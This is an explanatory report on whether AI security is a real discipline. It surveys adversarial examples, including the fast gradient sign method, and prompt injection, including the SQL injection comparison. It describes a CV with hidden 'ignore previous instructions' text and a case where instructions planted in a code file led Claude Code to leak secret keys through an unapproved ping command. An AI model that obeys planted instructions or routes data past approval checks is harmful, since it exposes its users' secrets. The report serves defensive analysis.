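# Is AI security a real discipline or mostly hype, and how should security teams respond?

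## What is in dispute when people call AI security hype

AI security is the protection of artificial intelligence systems from attackers. An attacker might put tape on a stop sign so that a self-driving car's vision software fails to recognize it, or hide instructions in an email so that an AI assistant forwards its owner's correspondence to a stranger. Academics studied how to fool image software well before the chatbot boom, when companies began selling protective products. Security practitioners now disagree about whether AI security is a new field or old work under a new name, and many of the doubters call it hype, a word that covers several different complaints.

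### Models, agents, flaws and patches

Most of the current argument concerns large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a program that has learned from an enormous quantity of text to predict what text comes next; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on one. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training, so no programmer wrote a line of code telling it to answer one question and refuse another. An agent is an LLM plus tools. The model still only produces text, but the software around it treats some of that text as commands to, for example, send an email, run a program or book a flight. Someone who fools an agent may therefore cause a harmful action, whereas a fooled chatbot only produces bad text.

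A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) lists it with two other elements of any security problem: an asset worth protecting, such as a model or the data behind it, and an adversary who wants to steal or corrupt that asset. In ordinary software, the vulnerability is usually in specific lines of code, such as those where a programmer forgot to check the length of an input. The maker fixes those lines and releases the correction as a patch, and customers who install it no longer have that flaw. A lot of security work depends on this cycle. Public catalogues give each flaw a number, scanners look for it, and managers track how many days pass before the patch is installed.

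Lin and colleagues also separate security from AI safety, which deals with harm that nobody intended. They use the example of sending a message. A checksum (a short number computed from the text) lets the recipient notice if noise on the line has garbled the message. But an eavesdropper who rewrites the message can compute a new checksum to match, so stopping the eavesdropper takes cryptography and a secret key. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that invents a medical fact has a safety problem, while one that an attacker has steered into leaking patient records has a security problem. Not everyone makes this distinction. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) calls AI security a "discipline" and includes accountability in its definition, alongside the traditional aims of keeping systems confidential, intact and available.

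### Three activities with one name

People also use "AI security" to mean things other than protecting AI. NIST, the US government's standards institute, separated the meanings in a December 2025 draft guide under the headings Secure, Thwart and Defend. "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, which is AI security proper. "Thwart" covers AI-enabled attacks, where an AI system does some or all of the attacker's work and the target can be anything. "Defend" covers AI for defence, where security teams use AI to find flaws, sort alerts or respond to intrusions.

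Companies disagree about which of these meanings "AI security" should have. IBM's *What is AI security?* is mainly about using AI for defence, though it mentions the other meanings. Palo Alto Networks, a large security vendor, lists that usage as a misuse of the term. The IBM page includes a projection that the "AI security market" will grow from about $20 billion in 2023 to about $142 billion in 2032, but that figure probably doesn't show how much companies will spend on protecting their chatbots.

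The vocabulary became even more confusing in September 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "superintelligence", or "SI". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported that some agencies still use the old term. Recent federal guidance on "the security of SI systems" is about AI security in the ordinary sense.

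One incident shows what goes wrong when people mix the meanings. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a report on a group it called GTG-1002, which it tied to the Chinese state and which had used Anthropic's own model, Claude, to spy on other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* is evidence about AI-enabled attacks. Security companies put it to other uses within weeks:

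- WitnessAI's *The GTG-1002 Campaign Against Anthropic* calls the episode "definitive proof" that security must understand context, in the course of arguing that companies need a single control layer over their own employees' AI use, models and agents.
- Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* (2025) counts more than 30 targets and calls for an immediate shift away from human-led, reactive security.
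- Tenable's *Agentic AI Security* finds in the same attack a lesson about basic hygiene, since the intruders relied on familiar techniques and existing tools.

WitnessAI's inference is the weakest of these. A spy's use of Claude to break into a bank doesn't show whether the bank's own customer-service bot leaks data. The misuse is evidence of how well Anthropic guards Claude, but the bank can't buy a product to fix that. Palo Alto Networks has a better argument, because faster attacks affect how fast defenders must work. But a successful attack by AI doesn't show that AI is good at defence.

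### Three questions

Even when the discussion is limited to protecting AI systems, people who say "hype" may be disputing whether a weakness is new, whether it causes much harm in practice, or whether the proposed remedies, including the products on sale, work. All three questions apply to any claim in this area.

An answer to one of these questions settles little about the others. Missing patches in ordinary software are an old problem with well-known harms, and the remedy works when people apply it, but they apply it slowly. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) cites Verizon's finding that companies took a median of 43 days to patch critical flaws in 2025, up from 32 the year before. The taped stop sign is nearly the opposite case. It exposed an odd and interesting weakness in machine vision, but Schulhoff, in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, knew of no real-world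 case of such an attack. A security manager could accept the stop-sign result as good science and still reasonably spend nothing on it.

Complaints about hype don't always imply disbelief, either. In *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act*, the analyst firm Forrester criticized "security vendor hype" over AI-powered attacks and then treated the GTG-1002 disclosure as important news.

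Answers about harm go out of date fastest. Around the start of 2026, Schulhoff wrote that nobody had yet seen a really damaging attack that worked by tricking an LLM, and that this was partly because companies had not deployed many agents and the agents were not very good. If that explanation is right, the lack of damaging attacks becomes less reassuring as companies deploy more agents and the agents improve.

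### What makes a discipline

A further question is whether AI security is a "real discipline", and the literature on academic disciplines offers some criteria. *What Are Academic Disciplines?* (Krishnan, 2009) lists six: an object of study, a body of specialist knowledge about it, theories that organise that knowledge, a technical language, research methods suited to the object, and institutions such as university departments and professional associations. Few fields need to meet all six. Universities teach English literature, for example, even though it lacks a unifying method and a stable object of study.

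Hammarfelt, in an encyclopedia entry on the concept of a discipline, puts most weight on institutions, meaning who trains newcomers, who controls the journals and jobs, and what norms of credibility members share. Hammarfelt also repeats a warning from the history of psychology, which claimed areas such as personality and motivation before it had contributed much to them. A new field can acquire courses, conferences and certificates fairly easily, before it has produced much knowledge. In a practical subject like security, it therefore makes sense to look first for problems of its own, methods that improve over time and some way to settle disagreements, and only then for trained people and places to train them.

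*Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) gives one account of how security improves, borrowing from Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who described how mathematics advances through counterexamples. Somebody claims that a system is secure, somebody else breaks it, and the next claim has to account for the break. Over many rounds, the gap between the formal guarantee and the actual system shrinks. By this test, AI security is learning if each broken defence leads to a stronger one, but not if vendors keep selling the broken one or the two sides can't agree on what counts as a break.

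Ordinary cybersecurity went through the same argument about its status. *Science of Cyber Security as a System of Models and Problems* (2015) opens by saying that few things are "more suspect" than the announcement of a new science, then tries to map the new science's problems. Even people who wanted such a science could not say whether it was a science in its own right or a branch of an older one. Attackers kept breaking into computers throughout, so doubt about a field's academic standing is poor evidence that its problems are imaginary.

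Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI security has some of the marks of a real discipline but not others. In November, NIST (2026) released for comment a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which now includes an index for attacks on agents. The taxonomy's stated purpose is to give the field a common language. But *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which draws on more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research, reports that governments, AI labs and large companies have yet to put systematic, sustainable security practices in place.

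### The main positions

In 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made an early case for securing AI like other software. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Lai and Spring complained of the "mysticism" around AI and argued that because "AI is a type of software system," its makers should do what all software makers should do. They wrote that programs that open model files should guard against malicious code inside them, AI flaws should get numbers in the public CVE catalogue, and the inventory of a product's components should list its models and their data.

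Lai and Spring conceded that inputs crafted to make a model misclassify are "practically different" from the bad inputs that security people already handled, even if the two are conceptually similar. They argued, however, that AI-specific problems matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure, because an attacker who wants to change a model's output doesn't need to craft such inputs if the server underneath has a known vulnerability. This is hard to fault as advice on where to start, but it assumes that breaking into the server is the easier route. An attacker can reach an assistant that reads its owner's email just by emailing the owner.

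Chirravuri (2026) pushes the argument further in *Why AI Security Is Just Application Security*, saying that AI security belongs inside application security, the established work of keeping programs free of exploitable flaws, because both involve deciding whether to trust the input, how much access to grant, and where things came from. The one novelty Chirravuri sees is that an AI system can respond differently to identical inputs. That is a big change for testers, who rely on consistent behavior when they fix a flaw and then check the fix. Chirravuri also admits that securing agents breaks many of the rules behind older tools.

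Sander Schulhoff, who ran HackAPrompt, a public competition in attacking LLMs that collected over 600,000 attack prompts, argues that AI differs in kind from other software: "you can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain." Schulhoff writes that a programmer who fixes an ordinary bug can be 99.99% sure it is gone, while one who tries to fix a bug in an AI model can be 99.99% sure it is still there. The percentages are rhetorical, but the point is serious. A developer can train a model to resist one malicious wording and still leave countless others that work, because there is no faulty line of code to rewrite. The main example is prompt injection, in which an LLM application treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction.

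NIST (2026) has since announced a mathematical proof that extends to AI the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which set limits on what formal systems can prove. NIST presents the proof as support for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating. The proof gives Schulhoff's side less support than it appears to, because ordinary software also needs constant monitoring and updating, and nobody expects to rid it of every flaw. An impossibility result would show a difference in kind only if it applied to AI but not to other programs.

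The slogan is also awkward because organisations have always depended on brains they couldn't patch. A commenter under Schulhoff's post noted that there are also practically endless ways to trick a person, although people tend to catch on after a few attempts. Companies cope with gullible staff partly by limiting what any one employee can do. Schulhoff similarly recommends running an AI's code in isolation and restricting its access to data. Most of the prompt injection vulnerabilities Schulhoff sees come from neglecting those ordinary precautions. Schulhoff and CISA are therefore much closer in their practical advice than their theories suggest, though Schulhoff would give the work to an AI researcher before a traditional security specialist.

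A third view is that the security problem is real but the products sold to fix it are hype. Schulhoff holds this view too, arguing that the filters and automated testing tools on the market don't deliver what buyers think they are getting. It is compatible with the view that the model can't be patched, because if nobody can patch it, a vendor who promises to is selling something that nobody has. But a person can hold either view without the other. In January 2024, *Security for AI is the Next Big Thing!* (2024) complained that every vendor was describing its existing product in AI language, and one can agree with that without any opinion on whether models can be patched. Someone could also think the weakness permanent and still pay for a filter that stopped most attacks. Readers who see "bullshit" in Schulhoff's title might miss that Schulhoff considers the underlying problem new, unsolved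 and about to get worse.

Others argue that AI speeds up old risks without changing the fundamentals of security. In TechRadar's *Why AI is accelerating old cyber risks, not creating new ones*, Ed Williams, who heads penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts) at the security firm LevelBlue, writes that unpatched systems, weak identity controls and excessive privileges were the problem five or ten years ago and still are, but attackers now find them faster. He worries that treating AI as an exceptional threat pushes security teams towards "AI-specific" solutions while old gaps, such as incomplete lists of the machines a company owns, stay open. Goldfarb (2026) makes the same argument in *AI Has Changed Attack Speed, Not Security Fundamentals*. Kudelski Security's *A Reasoned Take on Mythos for Security Leaders*, a response to the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model, makes it more gently,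 granting that the advances were real but insisting that they made the basics more important.

Most of Williams's argument is about AI-enabled attacks, so it doesn't contradict Schulhoff. Attackers who use AI to work faster and an LLM that follows instructions planted in its input are separate problems, and an organization can have both. The two disagree about prompt injection, which Williams treats as a matter of familiar concepts such as checking inputs. Schulhoff's central argument is that such checks don't work on an LLM.

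Faster attacks can also change how a company needs to defend itself. If it takes 43 days to install a critical patch and attackers need hours to exploit the flaw, patching faster may not be enough, and the company may have to rely on measures that protect it while the flaw is still open. Axios reports that the security chief of AT&T and the chair of the RSAC conference are urging this kind of shift, towards prevention and stronger identity checks, which are old measures used under a new plan.

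### Who sells what

Nearly everyone in this argument has something to sell. WitnessAI, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks sell products for protecting AI, and they gain if buyers think the threat is new. Companies that emphasise security fundamentals also have a commercial interest. Tenable sells exposure management, which means finding and ranking an organisation's weak points, and it concludes in its article on GTG-1002 that the need for exposure management has never been greater. LevelBlue and Kudelski Security sell security services, and Chirravuri works for Thales, which sells security products. Anthropic sells the model that the spies used, so it has a reason to play down the failure but also a reason to advertise what the model can do. CISA and NIST have no products to sell, though CISA was already running its Secure by Design campaign and extended it to AI in the 2023 post.

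None of this makes anyone wrong, but it suggests giving extra weight to claims that cost the speaker money. Schulhoff sells AI security training, yet tells readers that in "99% of cases" their company has no need to worry about these attacks. The same post also advises companies to find or train an expert who deeply understands the subject, and it ends with advertisements for Schulhoff's courses, certification exam and private consulting.

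## Adversarial examples: a decade of research with few attacks

The taped stop sign came out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model misclassify them. Researchers have published thousands of papers on these attacks but have found far fewer cases of criminals using them, at least in the form most of the papers describe.

### From spam filters to stop signs

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates research on adversarial examples to work on spam filters in 2004, and calls the 2014 start date given in many papers a misconception. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a spammer could get past a filter with a few changes that left the message readable. The filters were linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each word and compare the total with a threshold. A spammer could misspell the words that counted against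 a message, or pad it with words that usually appear in legitimate mail.

Real spammers did both. In 2005 they also began putting the message inside an image, where text filters couldn't read it. Filter makers added software to extract the text, so spammers covered their images in random noise. Later filters used classifiers trained on the visual features of spam images. Image spam declined, although spammers kept finding other tricks. Security companies have therefore dealt with attacks on machine learning for a long time. In the abstract of a 2024 conference talk, which appears in tl;dr sec's *Every AI Talk from BSidesLV and BlackHat USA 2024*, Sven Cattell complained that "several well oiled teams" had been managing AI risk for over a decade before the new wave of AI red teamers arrived.

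The image work of 2013 and 2014 attracted much more attention. Szegedy and colleagues took pictures that a neural network classified correctly and changed the pixels too slightly for people to notice, and the network then misclassified them. Other networks, including ones with a different design or training data, often misclassified the same altered pictures, so an attacker could prepare a picture on one model and use it against another.

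Researchers then moved from image files to physical objects. *Adversarial machine learning*, an encyclopedia entry, describes two examples. Researchers altered a stop sign so that a driving system classified it as a merge or speed-limit sign, and the security company McAfee used a two-inch strip to make Tesla's former Mobileye system drive 50 mph over the limit.

Physical attacks are harder than digital ones because the attacker does not control exactly which pixels reach the model. In a talk on attacking traffic-sign software, Hammel showed a stop-sign image that a model read as a speed limit of 50 with 99.9% confidence. When Hammel photographed the same image with a smartphone, the model read it as a stop sign. Larger stickers survive changes of angle and lighting better, but people are more likely to notice them. *How stealthy is stealthy* (2025) points out that even online, ordinary JPEG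 compression can erase a subtle alteration.

### How to make one

The best-known recipe is the "fast gradient sign method" of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It gives the change η that an attacker should add to an input x:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the model's error on the input x, given that the right answer is y and the model's internal numbers are θ. The gradient, ∇ₓJ, gives the rate at which the error would rise if each pixel became brighter. The sign function keeps only whether that rate is positive or negative. The attacker therefore changes every pixel by the same small amount, ε, making it brighter or darker depending on which increases the error. Training a network uses much the same calculation, but adjusts θ to reduce the error.

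A toy example shows why tiny changes can have a large effect. Suppose a linear classifier takes images of 10,000 pixels, each with a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It multiplies each pixel by a weight of either +1 or −1, adds up the results, and labels the image a stop sign if the total is above zero. One photograph scores 40. The attacker darkens every pixel with a weight of +1 by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a weight of −1 by 0.01. Each change lowers the total by 0.01, so the 10,000 changes together lower it by 100, to −60, and the classifier no longer labels the image a stop sign.

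With only 100 pixels, the same trick would lower the score by 1. Random changes of 0.01 to all 10,000 pixels would also typically move the score by only about 1, because most of them would cancel out. This is why a model can do very well on ordinary noisy images and still fail against an attacker.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They used an ε of 0.25, much larger than in the toy example, but people could still read the digits because they were almost pure black and white.

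One theory holds that adversarial examples fool neural networks because the networks behave in a mostly linear way around any given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction, which contradicts the theory's basic assumption. The attack works whether or not the theory is right, so researchers could produce the failure on demand for years while still disagreeing about its cause.

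### Why the defences kept failing

One defence is to train the model on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with a network that read handwritten digits, and its error rate under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But they made the test examples with the same method as the training examples, and a real attacker can use a different one.

Many later defences looked better than they were. The best-known demonstration, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), examined the nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and got around seven of them. The standard attacks need a usable gradient, and some defences had merely made the gradient hard to compute, for instance by adding randomness. When the attacks failed, the defence's inventors took this as a sign that the model had become robust. But its weaknesses remained,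 and an attacker could find them by approximating the gradient another way.

Researchers concluded that they should test a defence with an adaptive attack, designed against that defence by someone who knows how it works. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes adaptive attacks as foundational to AI red teaming. This is the kind of progress one would expect from a discipline, although the field improved its tests much more than its defences. Developers of LLM defences had to relearn the lesson in 2025, when researchers broke twelve such defences in a single study.

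The defences that do help require much more computing. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, by Raff, Benaroch and Farris, estimates that training a robust model takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as training an ordinary one. Robust models also tend to make more mistakes on normal inputs.

### The critics inside the field

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who had built the field. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), which Goodfellow co-authored, argues that defence papers had mostly studied "abstract, toy games". In the usual game, the attacker receives an image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers would face that restriction.

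They give the example of someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match, who needs to get past software that recognises copyrighted video. Pirates really do crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers are on their side and will put up with it. A defence against invisible changes to pixels wouldn't necessarily stop them. The stop sign example has a similar problem, since anyone who wants cars to drive through a junction can take the sign away.

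Gilmer and colleagues also argued that the weakness was not unique to machine learning, because camouflage fools people and a crafted input can fool a hand-written program. They exempted older work on spam, malware and network intrusion from their critique because it dealt with realistic attackers.

Four years later, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for real-world attackers for their paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. The idea came from a research seminar that July, where people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess". They first searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

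They then examined a commercial phishing detector that uses image classifiers to recognise fake login pages. In July 2022 the detector had marked 9,174 pages imitating 40 commonly targeted websites as "uncertain". Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The phishers had used crude methods. They altered the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. Some pages left out the logo. None of these methods requires computing a gradient, and phishers have used similar tricks against text-recognition software for decades.

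The paper also describes Facebook's defences against spam, where the image classifier is only the last of four layers. The earlier layers check for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual activity. The first layer will probably block an attacker who tries to probe the classifier with thousands of test images, and a blocked attacker usually can't tell which layer was responsible.

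Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 88 relevant papers published at the four top security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% tested on images, while only 5% considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection. One in five experimented on a real machine-learning system.

Cost explains much of the gap between research and attacks. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security firm Sophos, wrote that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving an obvious trace, not optimising an adversarial example. He also asked why a company should prioritise adversarial examples when more common attacks were already getting past its detectors. This is a good argument, but it might not hold if AI agents make such tools cheap to build.

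The phishing study also has a weakness, because it looked only at pages about which the detector was uncertain, and a good adversarial example can make a model confidently wrong. In one of the 2014 experiments, a network misclassified the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. A phishing page that fooled the detector this thoroughly would have passed as legitimate, and the researchers would never have inspected it. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) ended their conference presentation of the work by asking whether real attackers compute gradients and answering "We cannot prove it (yet)."

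### What practitioners reported

Surveys also suggest that attacks specific to machine learning are rare. In 2020 the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning about the attacks they had seen. Of these, 17.3% said that somebody had circumvented their AI systems, but when asked for details, only five people described an attack specific to machine learning. Three of the five attacks involved evasion, meaning altered inputs.

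Even those three are doubtful. Two involved image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the respondents weren't sure that anyone had caused them on purpose. In the third, job applicants tailored their applications to suit a screening system. The other two reports described poisoning, which means corrupting the training data. In one, employees who feared that automation would replace them sabotaged the data they were supposed to label.

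These numbers do not measure how often attacks happen. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and online communities, and many answers were too vague to classify. Only 28.7% of respondents reported knowing about adversarial machine learning, so some might not have recognised an attack. The count also missed at least one real case of evasion, which a respondent mentioned while answering a different question. Users had tested comments to learn what set off the company's spam and abuse models, a trial-and-error method that requires no mathematics, and had shared their findings with others.

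People who worked for IT security companies rated evasion as more relevant than other respondents did, which makes sense because attackers try to get past their models. A company that uses a model to plan its own stock levels has much less to worry about. The most common reasons respondents gave for dismissing evasion were that outsiders couldn't get at the inputs and that the attack didn't apply to their work.

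But some companies that did need to protect their machine-learning systems weren't ready to do so. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020) reported that most of the 28 organisations interviewed lacked the tools to protect these systems or respond to attacks on them.

### Attacks on working systems

The best recent evidence that the academic attacks can matter comes from Gmail. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika, a neural network that helps Gmail identify each attachment's file type and send it to the right malware scanner. An attacker who makes a malicious PDF look like another type of file can get it sent to a scanner that isn't built to examine PDFs, and so avoid the much harder job of fooling the PDF scanner.

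Google had published Magika's code and parameters, and Gmail used the same version, so the researchers could compute gradients directly. Changing 13 bytes of a file was enough to fool Magika in 90% of cases. They also built samples that evaded Gmail's entire detection pipeline. They then worked with Google on a stronger version, now in use, which a well-resourced attacker who changes 50 bytes can fool only 20% of the time. They argue that a defence doesn't have to be perfect as long as the model is no longer the easiest way in. The research was authorised, and Nasr and colleagues themselves say they know of very few cases where real adversaries have used gradients to cause harm.

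Raff and colleagues found another credible case in the antivirus product Cylance. People who took the product apart could find the strings of text it associated with harmless programs, and malware containing those strings passed as benign. They had rediscovered the trick of adding good words to spam. Raff and colleagues are sceptical of most supposed real-world attacks, but they accept that a more robust model was one of the few workable remedies here, since anyone can buy antivirus software and study it at home. They are less impressed by a patterned sticker that confuses facial recognition when worn on a hat, since guards would probably notice the person wearing it.

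Papers from 2026 still report that criminals rarely use optimised attacks. Pustozerova and colleagues write that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers, and have not yet used optimised attacks on a large scale. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar point about software that detects network intrusions, arguing that attackers normally can't see the model and do better with simple blind changes. However, both papers rely on earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues for this point, so they add less independent evidence than they seem to.

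Nobody has a good count of attacks, either. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) found in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* that practical standards for reporting AI security incidents were still lacking. Research on defences also has gaps. Roh, Jeon and colleagues (2025) found that earlier studies of phishing detectors had mostly tested individual neural networks and had never tested a whole system under practical conditions.

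It is therefore reasonable to treat adversarial examples as a sound scientific problem that has caused little measured harm in its best-known form. Evasion in general has caused plenty of harm, such as the spam that got past filters in 2006. The research may also have come before the attacks. The Gmail team fixed a serious hole without waiting for a criminal to find it, and they used methods that critics had called impractical.

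Whether a company should pay for a robust model depends on its opponents and on what a successful attack would cost. Raff and colleagues offer a simple way to calculate this. Suppose an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, all of which succeed. If a successful attack costs the same as any other mistake, a robust model is worth having only if it is at least 94.05% accurate, before counting the extra cost of training. If an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the robust model needs to be only about 86% accurate. A bank's fraud team could easily be in the second situation, but most companies have no reason to think they are.

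## Prompt injection: a new kind of vulnerability or an old one

Prompt injection requires none of the mathematics behind adversarial examples, since an ordinary email can carry the attack. The programmer Simon Willison named it after SQL injection, an old attack on databases, because both exploit programs that mix trusted and untrusted text (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). Programmers know how to stop SQL injection. Whether AI has a security problem of its own depends largely on whether they can stop prompt injection the same way.

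### How programmers stop SQL injection

SQL is the language that many programs use to query databases. Suppose a shop's website asks a customer for a name and looks up the matching record. A careless programmer builds the query by joining pieces of text:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
database.execute(query)
```

If the customer types `Alice`, the database looks for a customer named Alice. An attacker types `' OR '1'='1` instead, which produces this query:

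```sql
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The quotation mark at the start of the attacker's text closes the name early, so the database treats what follows as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, every record matches, and the attacker gets the whole customer list.

The remedy is a parameterised query:

```python
database.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?", [name])
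```

The program now sends the command and the name separately. The database works out the structure of the command first, treating the question mark as an empty slot for one value. When the attacker's text arrives, the database can only compare it with the names on file, and no customer is named `' OR '1'='1`. This works for any text an attacker could type, so the programmer doesn't have to guess which inputs are malicious.

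### A CV with hidden text

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that thinking of prompt injection as another form of SQL injection is dangerous. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruitment system that sends an LLM each candidate's CV with an instruction to score whether it meets the employer's requirements. One candidate adds hidden text to their CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview.

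The recruiter might never see this sentence, since it could be in white text on a white page, but the software that extracts text from the file includes it anyway. The software joins the employer's instruction and the CV into one prompt, much as the careless programmer joined the name to the query. It then splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model uses the whole sequence to calculate which token is likely to come next. The software adds a token to the end and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

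The LLM processes the employer's sentence and the candidate's sentence as tokens in the same calculation. If the candidate's sentence makes "approve" a more likely continuation than "reject", the system will probably approve the candidate. Unlike a database, an LLM does not fix the structure of a command before processing the value.

A developer can put the CV between markers, such as XML tags, and train the model to ignore any instructions inside them. David C recommends marking outside text this way because it makes attacks harder. But the markers are tokens too, and the model has only learned a tendency to treat the text between them differently. Markers therefore make the model less likely to follow instructions in the CV, but they don't restrict what it can do with the text in the way a query parameter restricts what a database can do with a value.

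Filters that look for malicious text also only make attacks less likely to succeed, and commercial filters have done badly against determined attackers. David C points out that an attacker can rephrase "ignore previous instructions" in endless ways. Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks fails by the standards of application security, because attackers will look for the 1% it misses.

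It may still be possible to build an LLM that separates instructions from data. Ordinary computer memory also holds both as the same kind of bytes, and attackers used to exploit this by sending data that the processor then ran as code. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that the remedy was to let an operating system mark each region of memory as writable or executable, but not both. The paper leaves open whether anyone can build an LLM with a provable separation of this kind, but conjectures that persistent attackers will always get around defences inside the model. David C says only that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

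Developers also might not want a strict boundary, because people want agents to follow some of the instructions they come across. A database never needs to run a customer's name as a command, but an agent learning to use new software has to do what the manual says. So even if a model could identify every instruction in a web page, something would still have to decide which ones to obey.

Newer models resist the known attacks much better. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attack scenarios against each of five models with no outside defence. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. However, the attacks came from an existing benchmark, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the zero as immunity, since a large public competition found successful attacks on every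 leading model it tested. Better training makes an attacker's job harder, but it doesn't guarantee protection the way a query parameter does.

### The confused deputy

David C proposes that developers stop thinking of prompt injection as code injection and treat the LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase adapts an old idea from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program that a less privileged user tricks into misusing its authority.

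The original confused deputy was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes how it went wrong at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. The operators gave the compiler permission to write files in a directory called SYSX so that it could record statistics about its use. The company's billing file was in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

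Hardy considered making the compiler refuse that name, but the directory contained other sensitive files and might later contain more. The underlying problem was that the compiler got its authority from two sources, the operators and the user, and had no way to indicate which it was using. Hardy's solution was the capability, a kind of digital key that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The operators would give the compiler a key to the statistics file, and the user would supply a key to the output file, so a user without access to the billing file would have no key to it to supply.

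An email assistant is in much the same position as the compiler. It has its owner's authority to read and send mail, but it also processes text from strangers. But giving the model two keys wouldn't solve the problem. One part of the compiler's code wrote the statistics and another wrote the debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right key to each. An LLM has no such separate parts, so if it held both keys, it would select between them by the same next-token calculation that the stranger's text had influenced.

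For this reason, David C thinks developers can make an attack less likely and less harmful but can't rule it out. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs."

### The case that the cure is old

People who see AI security as ordinary security can accept all of this and reply that engineers have long built safe systems out of parts they don't trust. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, written by people from Google, Nvidia, several universities and elsewhere, makes the most detailed version of this argument. It argues that developers should treat the model the way an operating system treats an unknown program. The system should give the model only the access its task needs (the principle of least privilege), run it in a sandbox that limits what it can touch, and check every action it requests.

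The paper applies these principles to eleven real attacks on AI products. In one, researchers hid instructions in a code file that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was reading. The instructions told it to read secret keys from the developer's computer and send them out with `ping`, a command that tests network connections. Claude Code needed human approval to run many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not `ping`. It put the keys into the address it asked `ping` to contact, and the computer sent them out while looking up that address. Requiring approval for `ping` could have blocked this route, even if the model remained just as easy to fool.

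The paper finds that all eleven attacks violated secure information flow, the principle that sensitive data should only reach places permitted to have it. This is weak evidence for the paper's argument, because almost any data leak would count as a violation. The individual cases support it better, since many of the products gave the model access it didn't need for the job.

The same paper explains why the old principles are hard to apply to agents. The developer of an Android app knows what the app is for and can request a fixed set of permissions. An agent's job changes with every request, so something has to turn "sort out my trip to Leeds" into a list of permissions. If an LLM does this, the system relies on another model that can be confused. Tracking data is harder too. When an LLM combines a secret document with a public web page, nobody can tell which parts of its answer came from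 which source, so a cautious system has to label the whole answer both secret and untrustworthy. After a few steps, everything in the system has every label, so the labels are useless.

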